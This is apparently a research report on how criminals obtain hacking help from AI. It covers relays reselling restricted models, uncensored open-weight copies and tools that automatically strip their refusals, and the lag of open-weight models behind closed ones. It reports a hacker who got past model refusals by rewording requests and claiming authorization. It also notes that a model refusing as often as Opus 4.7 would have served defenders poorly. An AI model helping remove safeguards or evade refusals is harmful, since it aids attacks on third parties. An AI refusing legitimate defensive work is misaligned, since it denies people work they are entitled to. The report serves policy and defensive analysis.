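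The economics give a better reason to expect few such sales. A relay survives bans because it can replace accounts cheaply, but nobody can keep registering new vetted power companies to replace banned ones. Requests from hundreds of strangers would also stand out on a security team's account, and OpenAI's approved-network rule for GPT-6 Cyber would hinder most of them. Private sharing among a few people, as happened with Mythos Preview, is more plausible than open resale. By contrast, relays offer new public models almost immediately. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during one of the copying campaigns, the company behind the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

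OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, which accepts individuals, looks more exposed to resale than the tiers reserved for organisations. A real researcher could pass the checks and then sell access, although the newest models would still refuse much of what a criminal wanted. In a loosely similar case, Anthropic tightened verification for security research programmes in February 2026, before it announced Mythos Preview, because they were among the routes fraudsters most often used to set up accounts. It did not say whether those accounts had any special permissions.

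If relays start advertising restricted models, many of the offers will probably be fake. Few buyers have used Mythos, so few would notice a substitute. Outside researchers would also struggle to expose one, because Wu and colleagues' method needs answers from the official model for comparison. Anthropic or OpenAI could check much more easily by buying access from the relay, sending it a distinctive request, and searching their own records to see whether the request arrived and through whose account.

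## Do criminals use uncensored copies of downloadable models?

A criminal using a stolen account or a relay still sends every request to the provider's servers, but someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model on their own computer sends the provider nothing. The provider then has no account to ban and no traffic to watch. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access to the model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) adds that the user of a private copy can also switch off request limits and watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output).

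A hosting site can delete its copy of a model, but it seldom has the only one. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, for uncensored models and found that a third of those they identified were also on at least one of five other sites. Hugging Face mostly waits for users to complain before acting. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up.

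Deletion might still inconvenience some users. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that three accounts had published 52% of the repackaged copies on Hugging Face, which are compressed to run on ordinary computers. One of those accounts has since disappeared from the site, along with its models. Its disappearance makes new releases less convenient to get but doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

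### What it takes to remove refusals

Safety training mostly changes whether a model will answer and leaves its knowledge in place. Someone who has the parameters can train the model further until it complies, or edit the parameters directly. Editing takes a single graphics processor and no conventional retraining, according to Young (2026) in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*. Until late 2025, it also required some knowledge of how these models work internally. Then a programmer released a free tool that automated the editing, and new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, by 10a Labs' count. Most users don't need the tool, because they can download a model that someone else has already altered.

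Uncensored copies still don't answer every harmful request. In a sample that Lin and colleagues tested, models edited to remove their refusals answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for the originals. Models altered by further training answered 78%, compared with 21% for their originals.

Editing a model to remove its refusals also adds little skill, so a criminal who edits a small model is still limited by its abilities. In an experiment that Young cites, an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment, edited coding models complied with requests to plant flaws in software, but their success rate depended on their size.

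Newer models did not consistently keep more of their refusals than older ones in Young's tests, which covered five pairs of older and newer models, several removal methods and 972 harmful requests. With one family of methods, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors. With a different method, the range was from 26 points less to 34 more. Young gave every method the same limited number of attempts, but a determined attacker could make more.

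### Models that barely need altering

In 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was a few months behind the best closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

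GLM-5.2 is less permissive in general than SaferAI's "refused none" suggests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the model on its own servers and gave it 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit for a known browser flaw and stated no bad intent. The two results agree if SaferAI's tasks were more like those ten.

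The exploit tasks matter more for crime, because criminals don't have to say who they are, and a model that builds exploits on request is useful to them without any alteration. The same openness helps honest security researchers. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself after a breach. A model that refuses as often as Opus 4.7 would have been a poor choice for that work.

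GLM-5.2 is one of several open-weight models with weak safeguards. AISI's safety testers found that safeguards barely hindered their evaluations of recent open-weight models, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes GLM-5.2's successor as lacking meaningful safeguards. Counting only uncensored copies therefore misses some of the models that criminals could use.

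### Counting uncensored models

Counts of uncensored models vary with the method. Lin and colleagues started with 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored and trained a program to find others through shared ancestry and training data. The program identified 11,598, and a random check of 84 found no mistakes. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for telltale words, went through the accounts of prolific publishers and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. It found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026, though nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July 2026, based on publishers' own labels for their models.

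Most of these entries are duplicates. Compressed copies made up three-quarters of Lin and colleagues' total and about 70% of 10a Labs'. Lin and colleagues also counted models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1. Programmers have downloaded that model more than 19 million times as a starting point for all sorts of products, so its popularity doesn't indicate criminal demand. The whole category is also small. 10a Labs' total would be about 0.4% of the 3.27 million public model repositories that Düzgün (2026) scanned in November for *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

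Nor are most uncensored models meant for hacking. Lin and colleagues looked at how publishers described their models, many of which had several uses:

| Stated use | Models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 |
| Erotic role-play | 3,446 |
| Erotic stories | 2,369 |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |

Offensive cybersecurity appears in under 4% of the uncensored models, though that is still several hundred. A general uncensored model can also write a scam email as well as a specialised one.

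Programs built on these models show more clearly what people do with them. 10a Labs found 1,643 such programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking, fraud and malware but also content that exploits the absence of safeguards. Lin and colleagues had earlier looked at 229 programs and judged only 14 malicious, all for erotic role-play or stories rather than hacking. Their classification is more trustworthy, because two security professionals read the code and agreed closely, whereas 10a Labs again relied on an AI model. But their sample is older and much smaller, and use may have grown since. In 10a Labs' data, the number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140–188 a month in late 2025.

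Few of the 1,643 repositories seem popular. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or an average of about seven each. One user had published both a hacking assistant and a malware generator, which had 201 and 25 stars. These figures show that people built the tools and that others were curious about them, but not that anyone used them in an attack.

### What criminals have been seen doing

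Criminals discuss running models themselves. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Twenty promoted products, including WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users taught newcomers to set up a private substitute for WormGPT and similar subscriptions, and one user shared a script for doing so. There were few listings, but any number of readers can follow the same instructions.

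Some sellers have used open-weight models too, as the creator of the first WormGPT did. Sophos' researchers found a service called Luciferus on a hacking forum. Markovic (2026) says in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that the service can generate malware and is sold by subscription. Advertisements for such services can mislead researchers as well as buyers. In 2025 De Gregorio cited Xanthorox as an example of a purpose-built criminal model, but it turned out to use Gemini.

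None of these studies connects an uncensored model to a particular break-in. Anthropic could describe in detail how ShinyHunters' suspected affiliates used Claude against their victims because it keeps records of what its customers ask. Nobody keeps such records for a model running on a criminal's own laptop, so this difference in evidence doesn't show that criminals prefer closed models. De Gregorio points out that the lack of records also makes it hard to trace an attack back to a downloaded model. A phishing email or a piece of malware looks much the same whichever model wrote it.

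Investigators can still learn about private use from a seized computer, a gang's leaked messages or a criminal's carelessness. Sysdig's researchers could study the automated hacking tool in June only because its developer ran it on somebody else's open server. A survey of exposed servers would not measure criminal use accurately, because it would include hobbyists who forgot to set a password and miss any criminal who had set one. The number of criminals running their own models is therefore unknown, and the published evidence gives only a minimum.

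Malware could in principle carry its own model instead of calling a commercial one, and then no provider could disable it by revoking a key. However, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about four gigabytes even when each parameter is stored in four bits, which is a lot to copy onto an office computer unnoticed. An attacker could more easily have the malware call a model on their own server, but defenders can block that server once they find it.

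### Why sellers still rent

Xanthorox and Kriminal depended on Google and xAI even though they could have run uncensored models without supervision. Quality explains much of this choice. Ciancaglini and Sancho thought downloadable uncensored models were weaker than Gemini, and customers seem to notice the difference. Of the 52 websites that Lin and colleagues found using uncensored models, 71% also offered closed models or models with their safeguards intact. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, gave its higher-paying members GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1.

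Criminals also need hardware that can run these models. According to 10a Labs, 41% of the uncensored repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which a gaming computer or a good laptop can run. The most capable open-weight models need far more powerful hardware. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors from Nvidia's most expensive ranges. A gang could rent the same machines, but it would pay by the hour even when they sat idle, whereas a commercial API charges by the request.

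Ease of installation may matter more than either. Plenty of uncensored models already existed when the number of programs using them began to rise quickly in mid-2025, and the tool that automated the removal of refusals came months later. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, which lets a user install a model with a single command and appears in the instructions of 43% of the programs.

A seller can also legally rent an uncensored model, which requires neither a jailbreak nor a server. Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, paid the creator of a popular family of uncensored models to produce a version of a Mistral model, and it charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its main uncensored model. At least 77 projects on GitHub use Venice's service or that model, including one WormGPT clone. A 1,000-token request would cost a fiftieth of a cent, plus the charge for the answer, while Kriminal's customers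 paid about six cents a message. With margins that wide, a seller has little reason to use a worse model to save money. However, a seller who rents from Venice again depends on a company that can close their account.

Skilled criminals have little need for chatbot sellers and no reason to advertise the models they run themselves. So the fact that these sellers rent commercial models is weak evidence about what skilled criminals use.

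Downloading models also carries a risk. Düzgün's scan found five models on Hugging Face that hid malware or hijacked the user's software, with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid a program for taking over Windows computers. But these were only five models in 3.27 million, so the risk probably deters few people.

### Can open weights resist tampering?

In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that developers can meaningfully reduce the risks of publishing a model. One approach is to make refusals harder to remove. Researchers have tried training a model to keep refusing while they disrupt the part that produces refusals. They have also tried spreading the refusal through a longer answer and planting decoys that mislead editing tools. Young reviews some impressive results. Decoys cut the success of one automated attack on a small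 Llama model from 88.7% to 18%. With longer refusals, editing reduced a model's refusal rate by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models.

These results tend to hold only against the attack that the researchers had in mind. Several defences designed to resist further training did badly when another team edited the model instead. Given 96 attempts, the best edit succeeded 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% for a model with no defence. An attacker with a private copy can make all 96 attempts without being noticed and use the best one, whereas the provider of a closed model would have a chance to notice the earlier attempts.

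A more unusual defence is to train the model to give false answers to dangerous questions, on the assumption that people will remove its refusals. This might work well against a beginner who can't tell a good recipe from a bad one. It should work less well against someone writing an exploit, who can run the code to see whether it works.

If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns it, and an attacker can't get it by removing the model's refusals. The attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge, which takes data and money. Filtering suits subjects where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and few honest users need it. It suits hacking poorly, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same understanding as finding one to fix, and a model trained without any code that could teach this would be a poor programmer. As a compromise,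 De Gregorio suggests that developers publish most of a model and require an identity check for its most dangerous functions, but concedes that this is technically difficult.

Companies can also put a separate safety filter in front of any model. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that screens text and images. A hosting company might well use it, but a criminal running a private copy of a model would leave it off.

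These defences also depend on developers choosing to use them. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. If one developer makes its model's refusals much harder to remove, criminals can switch to another company's model if it is good enough for the job.

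## How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Once an open-weight model does a job well enough, a criminal no longer needs a stolen account or a relay. Defenders' head start therefore can't last longer than the open-weight lag, the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to seven months, largely because researchers tested different skills and counted from different dates.

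*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag at release as the number of days between the first day a closed model on public sale had an equal or higher score and the day the developer published the model's parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, and the two models' scores on a general index of ability were on a par. The lag was 95 days for the earlier Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

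The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The lag estimated at a model's release will therefore be lower than the lag estimated some months later.

The measured lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Suppose a company gives a model to vetted defenders in April and sells an equally good one to the public in July, and an open-weight model matches both in October. Raschka's method would give a lag of three months, from July to October, even though the defenders had a six-month head start.

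The measured lag can depend heavily on the choice of test. In July 2026, CAISI compared Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview. On school competition maths problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. On a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. CAISI had kept the second test private, so no developer could have trained a model on it. Z.ai had cited standard coding tests to place GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's private test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

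Testers also decide how many attempts each model gets, how long it may work and whether its safeguards are on. CAISI switched off the closed models' filters when it measured their skill. The public versions keep those filters on, so a criminal might get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a more skilled model that refuses.

### What the AI Security Institute measured

The most detailed study of the lag in hacking skills is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were probably the leading open-weight models when they came out.

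One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites and breaking weak cryptography. AISI considered 18 suitable for a technical person new to security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at all four levels. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, places V4-Pro lower on the same tasks, between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

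The other part was a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The model starts with a foothold in a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

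AISI concluded that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were four to seven months behind. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag. V4-Pro got less far through the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then.

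The open-weight models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| Network attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

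AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro fails through bad luck, but not if it lacks the skill for a particular step. AISI did not test whether they would help, and it notes that real costs may differ because it ran the open-weight models through other suppliers.

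AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks. A model may stall because it can't carry out the next attack or because it loses track of a long plan, and the results don't show which. The network also had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

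The most important caveat is that GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February, which came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April, those two models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warns that it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

### Why the estimates differ

CAISI used a different method and got almost the same result as AISI did on its short tasks. It combined several hacking tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's skill from which models solved which tasks. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, about four months behind, and level with GPT-5.2 in overall ability, about six months behind.

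Downloadable models were far behind the best closed ones. In ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, a model is given 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can from each. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, earned 21.4% of the available points, while Mythos Preview, a closed model, earned 57.2%.

Kimi K3 was unusually weak at hacking for its general ability. Raschka's figure of a 95-day lag makes it one of the closer followers overall. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so on an average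 of 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI give K3's overall hacking score a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it rests on this one test.

In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who could make 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. However, ten runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and an attacker on a real network may be detected before making 22 attempts.

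The security lab Irregular tested K3 on its own hardware. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the first verified solution by an open-weight model to any of a set of multi-stage attacks. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of them by the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve them in early 2026. By that measure the lag was about half a year. But one success is a low bar, and K3 solved none of a harder set that involves unknown flaws in real software. Irregular thinks open-weight models now fall short mainly in reliability over long operations, and less in basic security knowledge.

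The research group Epoch AI measures the general lag with an index that combines many tests. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models have trailed by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch found in October 2025. For hacking alone, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

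Most of the difference between Barry's figure and AISI's shorter estimate of four months for GLM-5.2 seems to come from the date from which the lag is counted. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and count back from late October. Z.ai had planned to publish the parameters in late August. Counting from then gives a lag of between four and six months, much like GLM-5.2's.

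| Estimate by | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag | Counted back from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | About 4 months | Release |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months | Release |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months | Release |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General ability | 95 days | Release |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days | Release |
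| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | October |

None of these figures is precise to the month. Mantell and Stewart warn that some hacking scores come from only a few tests. Even on Epoch's general index, the margin of error for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

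Downloadable models' lag in hacking skills has probably shrunk since 2025, although the estimate of the 2025 lag relies on AISI's unpublished testing. Their lag in general capabilities has been roughly steady. Both lags change in jumps rather than gradually. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only modestly better at hacking than an earlier DeepSeek model, whereas GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's exploit score within about two months. Defenders who plan around an average lag could be unprepared for a release like GLM-5.3.

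### What sets the lag

Computing power gives the closed companies an advantage. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, roughly a tenth of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, and took little more than a quarter of the computing used to train GPT-4 in 2023. Better training methods and data must account for most of that improvement. Methods spread quickly because developers publish many of them. DeepSeek, for example, published how it trained R1.

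A developer doesn't always need to train a model from scratch, either. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 purely by training GLM-5.2 further. The company had the model work in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces and rewarded it for completing tasks, including finding security flaws. Z.ai's engineers couldn't build enough workspaces by hand, so they had AI agents build some. This kind of training can improve a particular skill in weeks, which helps explain the jumps.

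Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, can shorten the lag further. A developer that distills a closed model saves much of the work of finding good answers itself. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but the leading providers forbid outsiders from distilling theirs.

Providers have direct evidence that outsiders try to copy their models. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which it normally only summarises. Google inferred from the range of questions that the organisers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in other languages. It says it recognised the attack as it happened and protected the full reasoning. Google attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, and had seen none by the state hacking groups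 it tracks. Anthropic has more specific evidence, having linked fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies.

These records show who asked for answers and how many they got, but not what the answers added to the finished model. Measuring that would require the developer's training data, or a comparison with a version trained without the copied answers. The providers also benefit commercially if people believe that rivals are copying them.

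The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, and of using Nvidia chips subject to American export controls. Raschka's dates imply that Claude Fable 5 reached the public around 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot released K3. Five weeks is long enough to collect Fable's answers and do some further training, but those answers can hardly account for the whole model.

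The Decoder suggests that distillation might also explain why K3 is weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer copying Claude's answers would collect many about programming and few about exploits. If this is right, filters stop individual criminals and also keep dangerous skills out of models that other companies later publish. But K3 would be similarly weak if Moonshot had simply not trained it for security work. Judging by GLM-5.3, a developer can add the missing skills through its own training.

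The White House argued in a memo of 23 April 2026 that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of GLM-5.1. A distilled model can overtake the original at a particular skill if its developer adds further training.

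Leaks can also shorten the open-weight lag, because rivals can use fraudulent accounts to distill a provider's model. A provider that fails to spot 20,000 fake customers may help a rival publish a better model sooner, and criminals could then download that model without ever having an account with the provider.

### Did open-weight models make restriction pointless?

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), an article in the legal and security publication Lawfare, argued that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Its main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker wasn't especially careful, and edited his résumé on a compromised server he was using for attacks. He often gave the models vague instructions and let them work out the details.

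The hacker told the models that he had permission to test his targets. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he got what he wanted by wording the request less aggressively and repeating that he was authorized. Uren believes the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model he could run on his own computer. Uren concludes that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans, and more into securing public and private systems.

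The example supports part of his case. Ordinary break-ins don't need the best models, and restricting Mythos doesn't stop a hacker who can manage with Opus 4.5. But the example provides little evidence about Mythos itself. When Uren's article appeared on 26 June, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which scored well under half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Uren acknowledges that open-weight models could not yet run fully automated campaigns and mainly sped up the work of experts.

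AISI answers this kind of argument by calling the lag "preparation time", in which defenders with closed models can act before others get the same skills without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic make a similar case for Project Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before September, when, in Anthropic's judgement, comparable open-weight models arrived. On this view, restricting access worked because it delayed criminals.

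The two sides agree on more than Uren's title suggests. Both expect the capability to spread, and both want defenders to repair their systems before it does. They disagree about whether a few months' delay justifies the drawbacks of restricting access, which depends on how much defenders can repair in that time. In four months, a browser maker that sends updates automatically can repair far more than a hospital whose equipment needs its manufacturer's approval for every change.

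In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) questions how much harm the delay prevented. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's parameters in April, with more attacks but no sudden change in kind. As evidence, Lambert cited how little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

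By 30 October, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. The original argument also doesn't account for the months defenders had spent fixing flaws with Mythos Preview and other closed models before GLM-5.3 arrived. A calm September therefore can't show what would have happened if criminals had got the same abilities in April, before those repairs.

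### Delaying and screening open releases

If the lag is useful, developers or governments could try to lengthen it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime. Defenders who fix half of their known flaws every two months would fix about 15% of them in two weeks, which is a modest gain. Only the chosen partners could start early.

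Z.ai also added filters, monitoring and refusal training, though Baptista and Chen report critics' reply that these are harder to enforce on downloaded copies.

Outside testers could examine a model before its developer publishes it. UK AISI and CAISI came close to this with Kimi K3, publishing their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the parameters. But the way Moonshot hosted the model meant they could run only some of their tests, and they had no power to postpone the release. A binding scheme would need earlier access, an agreed level of skill that triggers a delay, and somebody with the authority to impose one.

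A rule on open-weight models would also need to cover more than one country. On 3 December, by Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. If the rule bound only American developers, criminals could still download the stronger Chinese models.

One argument for open models is that restricting access leaves out some defenders. Z.ai argued that open-source programmers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools instead of depending on a few closed companies. A compulsory delay in releasing open models would make teams without vetted access wait longer for tools that larger organisations already have. Uren notes that vulnerability researchers are getting better at finding flaws with open-weight models, even when those models aren't the most capable.

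AISI lists further benefits of open-weight models. Defenders can run one without sending confidential code to another company, adapt it to their own systems and keep using it even if its developer loses interest. Researchers also need access to the parameters for some kinds of safety work. A short task that costs $12.50 with Opus 4.5 costs 28 cents with an open-weight model, so a volunteer could afford to check far more code, though criminals would also pay the lower price.

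## What happened when a downloadable model caught up with a restricted one?

In late August 2026, Z.ai published the parameters of GLM-5.3, a model that builds exploits about as well as the one Anthropic had kept from the public since April. Its release is the nearest thing so far to a natural test of access controls. If restricting Anthropic's model gave defenders a useful head start, they should have repaired much of the software worth attacking by the time criminals could download GLM-5.3.

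The test would be inconclusive if attacks stayed level after August. Anthropic could credit the repairs that Project Glasswing's members had made, while a sceptic such as Uren could answer that criminals never needed a model like Mythos. A sharp rise in attacks using GLM-5.3 would be more informative, because it would mean both that the ability was dangerous and that the head start had been too short.

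### Less than five months

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days later, but Axios reported that Z.ai held the parameters back for another two weeks. The head start is better measured to the parameters' publication, which makes it about 143 days, or 4.7 months.

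Many defenders had a shorter lead. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June had under three months, and volunteer programmers outside the vetted programmes had none, because they could download GLM-5.3 only when criminals could. In the invented example of 1,000 flaws, defenders who fix half of those remaining every two months would still have had about 200 open when GLM-5.3 arrived, while those who fix half every six months would have had about 580.

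The head start also ended sooner than Anthropic had expected. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. One company had one in less than three months, and gave it away under a licence that lets anyone use and change it.

GLM-5.3 is too big for a home computer. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would take up about 160 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. A criminal therefore has to rent data-centre hardware or pay a company that hosts the model. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, describes this rental bill as a lower barrier than the earlier one, an access programme for vetted defenders.

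### Was it really as good?

Anthropic published its own analysis of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. The most striking result, as Vonk reports it, comes from ExploitBench, the set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic also set the models 100 tasks that involved taking full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Even 4% is useful to a criminal, who can keep trying, and GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 matters more than its remaining two-point gap with Mythos Preview.

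The 50 successes don't show how many different flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws, so the 410 attempts average ten per flaw. The successes could come from five flaws that the model exploits every time or from all 41. If they come from only five, extra attempts wouldn't help an attacker exploit the other 36.

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had published a cooler assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best American models. The two sets of scores look hard to reconcile:

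| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits per attempt | Anthropic | 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |
| ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | CAISI | 61.1% | Best American score: 100% |
| Full control of open-source programs | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | Best American score: 44.4% |

Some of the difference comes from scoring, since CAISI counted each model's best attempt and gave credit for partial success. Much of the rest arises because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, while CAISI compared it with the best American models CAISI had tested. Four months before GLM-5.3's release is late April, within weeks of the announcement of Mythos Preview. So the two assessments roughly agree that GLM-5.3 had caught up with what defenders received in the spring, while the best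 closed models had moved further ahead. By October, an unreleased Anthropic model had built five working exploit chains against targets including Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026).

Both testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores flatter the closed models as tools for crime.

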